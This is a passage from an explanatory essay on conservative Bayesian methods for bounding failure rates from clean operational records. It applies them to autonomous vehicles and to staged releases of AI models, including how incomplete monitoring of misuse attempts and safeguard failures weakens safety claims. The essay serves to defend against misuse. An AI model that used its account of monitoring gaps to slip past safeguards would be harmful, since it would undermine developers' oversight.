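Greater confidence helps more than a stricter claim, as it did before release. After 1,000 clean demands, raising the assessor's confidence from 80% to 95% would lower the bound from 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, while tightening the claim from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ would lower it only to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵.

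The bound can fall further if she gives some probability to the system having no dangerous faults. In an example from the 2011 paper, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. After 1,000 demands without a failure, her bound is still about 0.0005, but it would be 0.000032 if 90 of those 99 percentage points were for the system having no faults. Such a belief is plausible for simple mechanisms, but hardly for an AI model's safeguards.

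### What strong prior confidence saves

An assessor can need a very large amount of safe operation to judge a self-driving car. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A RAND study calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers. The calculation uses the classical rule for clean tests, 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of miles.

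*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives 69 million miles for the same target. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is for a rate just above the human one. A car at that rate would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 99% for a car at a hundredth of the human rate. Driving that far without a fatality therefore raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 0.9 × 0.99 ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%.

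The two results mean slightly different things, since the classical 95% is not a probability that the claim is true. The lower figure depends on strong evidence gathered before the road test, such as simulations and checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the target, she needs 476 million miles, more than under the classical analysis.

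Prior confidence also becomes a disadvantage when accidents happen. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has had 43 fatalities and is claimed to be 20% safer than human drivers. With the 90% prior, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles to support that claim, compared with about 5 billion in the classical analysis.

### Confidence for a limited period

A company can start a small service without first proving that its cars will be safe for decades. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation the evidence supports at a chosen level of confidence. They call this amount the confidence horizon. If the system operates safely up to the horizon, the longer record justifies a new horizon.

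In their simplest version, the assessor gives a probability P to the system having no faults that could cause an accident. After *n* clean demands, the chance of getting through *m* more is:

**P(no accident) = [P + (1 − P)·(1 − z)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P)·(1 − z)ⁿ]**

This formula also uses the least favourable value of *z*, which differs from the one for the next demand alone. If P is 90% and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the formula gives at least a 94% chance of no accident. Compounding the bound for a single demand would give only 82%, which is needlessly pessimistic because a system that has no faults now will still have none later.

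When accidents are rare, the result depends on the ratio *m* ÷ *n*, so the horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation. The 2022 paper lists the prior confidence that different multiples require:

| Length of the future period | P needed for a 95% chance of no accident | P needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same as past operation | 82% | 96% |
| Five times past operation | 92% | 98% |
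| 100 times past operation | 95% | 99% |

A record of safe operation adds very little when the assessor is judging a period 100 times as long, because she needs almost as much confidence before seeing the record as she wants after it.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to a fleet of self-driving vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine. Five pilot vehicles operate for 24 months without an accident, giving 120 vehicle-months of experience. The assessor started with 92% confidence that the vehicles have no dangerous faults and requires a 95% chance of no accident, so the horizon is five times that experience, which is 600 vehicle-months, or another ten years for the same five vehicles.

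The company then starts adding ten vehicles a month. The horizon drops from ten years to ten months, because the growing fleet would use up the 600 vehicle-months in that time. The horizon grows again as long as the fleet has no accident. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The company can therefore choose a rate of expansion that leaves it enough time to react to bad news.

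Rushby argues that aircraft certification already works roughly like this. A new aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before approval, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. At the outset, regulators need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of flights by the few aircraft then in service. Experience from those months supports confidence in the next six.

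Bishop and colleagues do not expect an assessor to have substantial confidence that a car for public roads has no dangerous faults, since its software relies on machine learning. The method can still work for a short time if the assessor is confident that the accident rate is too low to matter over that time. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident of this and accepts a 10% chance of an accident, which allows future operation of up to three times past operation, measured in vehicle-months. The company tests one vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. It then has 13 vehicle-months of experience and can operate the nine vehicles for another 4.3 months.

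A single accident removes all the confidence that this method provides. This is sensible early on but less so later, because even an acceptable system eventually fails. If the limit is one failure per million demands, a system exactly at that limit has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first 100,000 demands. An assessor cannot determine from the calculation whether such a failure was bad luck or a sign that the system is worse than she thought.

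### What a staged AI release would need

Developers already release some models in stages, as OpenAI did when it gave trusted partners a preview of GPT-5.6. To calculate a confidence horizon from such a stage, a developer would first have to count real opportunities for harm, which for misuse are serious attempts rather than conversations. If 100 million conversations include 50 serious attempts to get help with a weapon, the developer can count only 50 demands on its safeguards, because the other conversations provide almost no evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an attacker.

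At 200 serious attempts a year, as in the earlier examples, 1,000 attempts without harm would take five years, but even one year would be useful. Suppose the developer starts with 80% confidence that at most one attempt in 100,000 leads to harm. After 200 attempts without harm, its bound is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, or 0.09 expected harmful events in the following year.

The bound assumes that the developer would have noticed any harm. If it would detect only one in ten successful attempts, 1,000 attempts with no detected success provide about as much evidence as 100 with perfect detection, and the bound rises from 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁴. Some harms appear only years later. A developer can estimate how much its monitoring misses by having staff stage attacks and counting how many the monitors catch, although staff may behave differently from real attackers.

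Looking for near misses, in which a protection fails but no harm follows, provides evidence sooner than looking only for harm. Suppose an attacker who gets past the safeguards has a 5% chance of causing harm. The developer examines 1,000 serious attempts and finds that none got past the safeguards. The 95% upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate is 0.3%, so the bound on harm is 0.3% × 5%, or 0.015% per attempt. If the developer had looked only for harm, the same 1,000 attempts would have given a bound on harm of 0.3%.

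The gain depends on the link between near misses and harm. If a new model raises the attacker's chance from 5% to 50%, the bound rises tenfold to 0.15%. Self-driving companies face a similar difficulty with disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues argue that a decline in disengagements is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

The demands in one stage also have to resemble those in the next. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer of driving to predict winter accidents, and note that one test vehicle cannot cover every region where a fleet will operate. A preview for trusted partners is similarly limited because they have little reason to attack the safeguards. It can show how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work, but a preview without incidents is weak evidence about what criminals will achieve after a general release.

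Finally, early failures must be small enough for the developer and the public to survive and learn from. A 5% chance of an accident may be acceptable for a test fleet of slow vehicles in a mine, but not for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. Suppose a model has operated for some period without a catastrophe, and the developer wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of one over the next period of the same length. By the formula for limited periods, the developer needs about 99.96% prior confidence that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. The clean record lets the developer tolerate four times as much doubt as it otherwise could, but the requirement is still very demanding.

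Staged release therefore works better against frequent, limited harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than against rare catastrophes. For rare catastrophes, the developer has to limit the possible damage in the first stage by other means, such as by admitting only vetted users and keeping the ability to cut off access.

### When the system or its surroundings change

These calculations assume that the failure probability will be the same in the period the developer wants to predict as in the period that supplied the evidence. Engineers can keep a few vehicles in a mine, and the tasks they do, almost unchanged. Bishop and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for consumer cars, whose software changes often, and advise using the simple model only for the short periods between upgrades.

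An AI service can change in several ways at once. A new version of the model may respond differently to an old attack, and it may be more useful to someone who gets past the safeguards. A new tool, such as access to a company's email, can turn a bad answer into a harmful action. New customers bring different requests, and attackers adapt even if the developer changes nothing.

A developer could still use the old system's record if it could show that the new system is no worse. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) points out that arguments of this type appear in the approval of many critical systems, under names such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent". However, the developer will rarely be certain that the new system is no worse.

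Zhao and colleagues calculate what the uncertainty costs. An old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The company then introduces a new version, or takes the same car to a new city, and needs to support the same claim with 95% confidence:

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
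|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from the start because the assessor began that earlier calculation with 90% confidence that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the calculation for the new version, the assessor has no such direct belief, only 80% confidence in a comparison. A company with separate evidence about the new version should therefore include it in the calculation.

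When a new model is more capable than the old one, an AI developer may find it hard to defend the claim that its risk is no worse. Better safeguards could offset the greater danger, but the developer would have to show that they do. The weaker model's record of safe operation does not show how much damage the stronger one could do if its safeguards failed.

### A change of season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) considers a smaller change, in which the same car operates in the same city, first in winter and then in summer. Difficult situations, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving. The assessor is therefore 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. She is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at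 most one situation in 10,000.

She wants to know how confident to be that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. With 200 clean summer situations and no winter evidence, the study reports a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to about 89.9%, after which more winter driving hardly helps. The study finds that those 1,000 winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones, so each of those winter situations is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one.

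The two percentages appear too high for a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the assessor divides her belief in this way:

- **70%:** the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in both seasons.
- **10%:** it is just above 1 in 1,000 in both seasons.
- **10%:** it is zero in winter and just above 1 in 1,000 in summer.
- **10%:** it is 1 in 10,000 in summer, but so high in winter that 1,000 clean situations rule it out.

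These beliefs satisfy all of the study's conditions. By Bayes' rule, they give a confidence of about 85% after the winter and summer evidence, while the study reports 89.9%. A similar check without the winter evidence gives about 83%, while the study reports 84.4%. The source of the difference is unclear because the study leaves out the proof of its theorem. With the corrected figures, winter driving raises confidence by about two percentage points instead of more than five.

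The change in this study was mild, and the assessor had weather and traffic data to support her belief that summer is no worse. The study leaves changes to the system itself, such as software updates and retraining, for future work, although these are the changes AI developers make most often.

### When the records leave something out

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) concerns the quality of the records. It considers a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous move. Some records show which type of failure occurred, while others show only that the monitor failed.

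If the monitor has never failed, assessors need the same number of correct decisions whether or not their records include failure types. After one failure, the number needed can differ. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as the calculation without failure types requires.

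The thousandfold difference holds only if the assessor can justify a small minimum probability for each type of failure. If she can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no amount of further clean operation is enough. Under the least favourable prior, a monitor that meets its target never makes this type of mistake, so one such mistake proves that the monitor does not meet the target.

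The calculation without failure types gives the more reassuring result because it leaves out this possibility, even though it uses the least favourable prior for its data. Salako and Muhammad therefore advise an assessor with incomplete records to repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and use the lowest resulting confidence. They caution that their results apply only between significant changes to the software or its environment.

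An AI developer would lose the same information if its logs recorded "classifier error" but not whether the classifier had missed a harmful request or blocked a harmless one. The logs also need to show which version of the model was in use, which tools it had and whether the safeguards were running. Conversations that fall in a gap like the one Anthropic discovered are not demands on the safeguard, so counting them as successes would make its record look longer than it is.

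### When the next model arrives within months

Suppose a developer replaces its model every four months. At 200 serious attempts a year, each model faces about 67. If the developer starts out 80% confident that each model's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, a clean record lowers the bound to about 1.3 × 10⁻³ per attempt by the time the model is replaced. If the developer had kept one model for five years, the bound would have fallen to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵.

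Now suppose the developer has kept a model for those five years and then replaces it. The developer is 90% confident that the new model is no worse, and believes that otherwise up to 1% of attempts could lead to harm. If the old model's clean record does not change those beliefs, the two-term formula gives 0.9 × 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than ten times the old model's bound. After another year and 200 clean attempts, the bound would be about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, still three times the old model's, and a developer that replaces its model every four months would not keep the new one that long.

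Some of the evidence carries over to a new model better than the failure rate does. The number of people who attempt serious misuse depends partly on the model, but last year's count is still a useful starting point. If the developer keeps the same monitoring system and response team, what it has learned about their reaction times still applies unless the new model makes attacks harder to recognise. Old failures are also useful, because an attack that worked on the last model is an obvious one to try on the next.

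The developer also builds a record of how often its safety claims turn out to be right. Each release tests the process that produced the claim, even though the model is different. If ten past claims have all held up, the formula used for the trick coin gives a probability of 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%, that the next claim is true. This could help justify a value for pL, which otherwise depends mostly on judgement.

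But a claim that nobody has disproved in four months may still be false. If a model's short period of use would reveal a false claim only 30% of the time, the same ten releases support a confidence of about 74%. The developer could improve on that by continuing to test old models after it replaces them, since a flaw discovered late still shows that the original claim was wrong.
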